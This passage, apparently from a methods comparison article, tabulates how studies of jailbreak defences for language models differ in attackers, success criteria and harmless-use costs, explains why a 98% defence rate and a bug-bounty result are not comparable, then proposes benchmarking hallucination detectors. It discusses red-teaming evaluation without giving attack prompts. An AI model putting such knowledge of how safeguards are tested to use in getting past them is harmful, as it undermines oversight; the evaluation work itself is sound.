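| Attackers | Published methods, one of which could adapt to the defence | Ten published methods | People offered rewards for breaking the system |
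| What counts as a serious failure | For most attacks, a rating of 10 out of 10 from GPT-4 | A successful attack according to GPT-4o | Detailed answers to more than five of the eight questions |
| Effect on harmless use | Quality ratings on 80 prompts | Comparison on AlpacaEval | Flag rate on a month of real traffic |

The 98% defence success rate in the first column can't be compared directly with the one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts in the last. The second figure counts every attempt by people searching for a weakness, and most of those attempts would fail against many systems. It also counts a vulnerability only when a single attack works on most of the questions.

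A direct comparison of hallucination detectors would be fairly easy to run. OpenHalDet stores its responses and labels so that researchers can add new detectors, and InterrogateLLM needs only the query, the response and a few example pairs. Running InterrogateLLM on the stored responses with one, three and five reconstructions would show how much each extra call improves accuracy, and whether generating five short questions detects hallucinations more accurately than generating five full answers.
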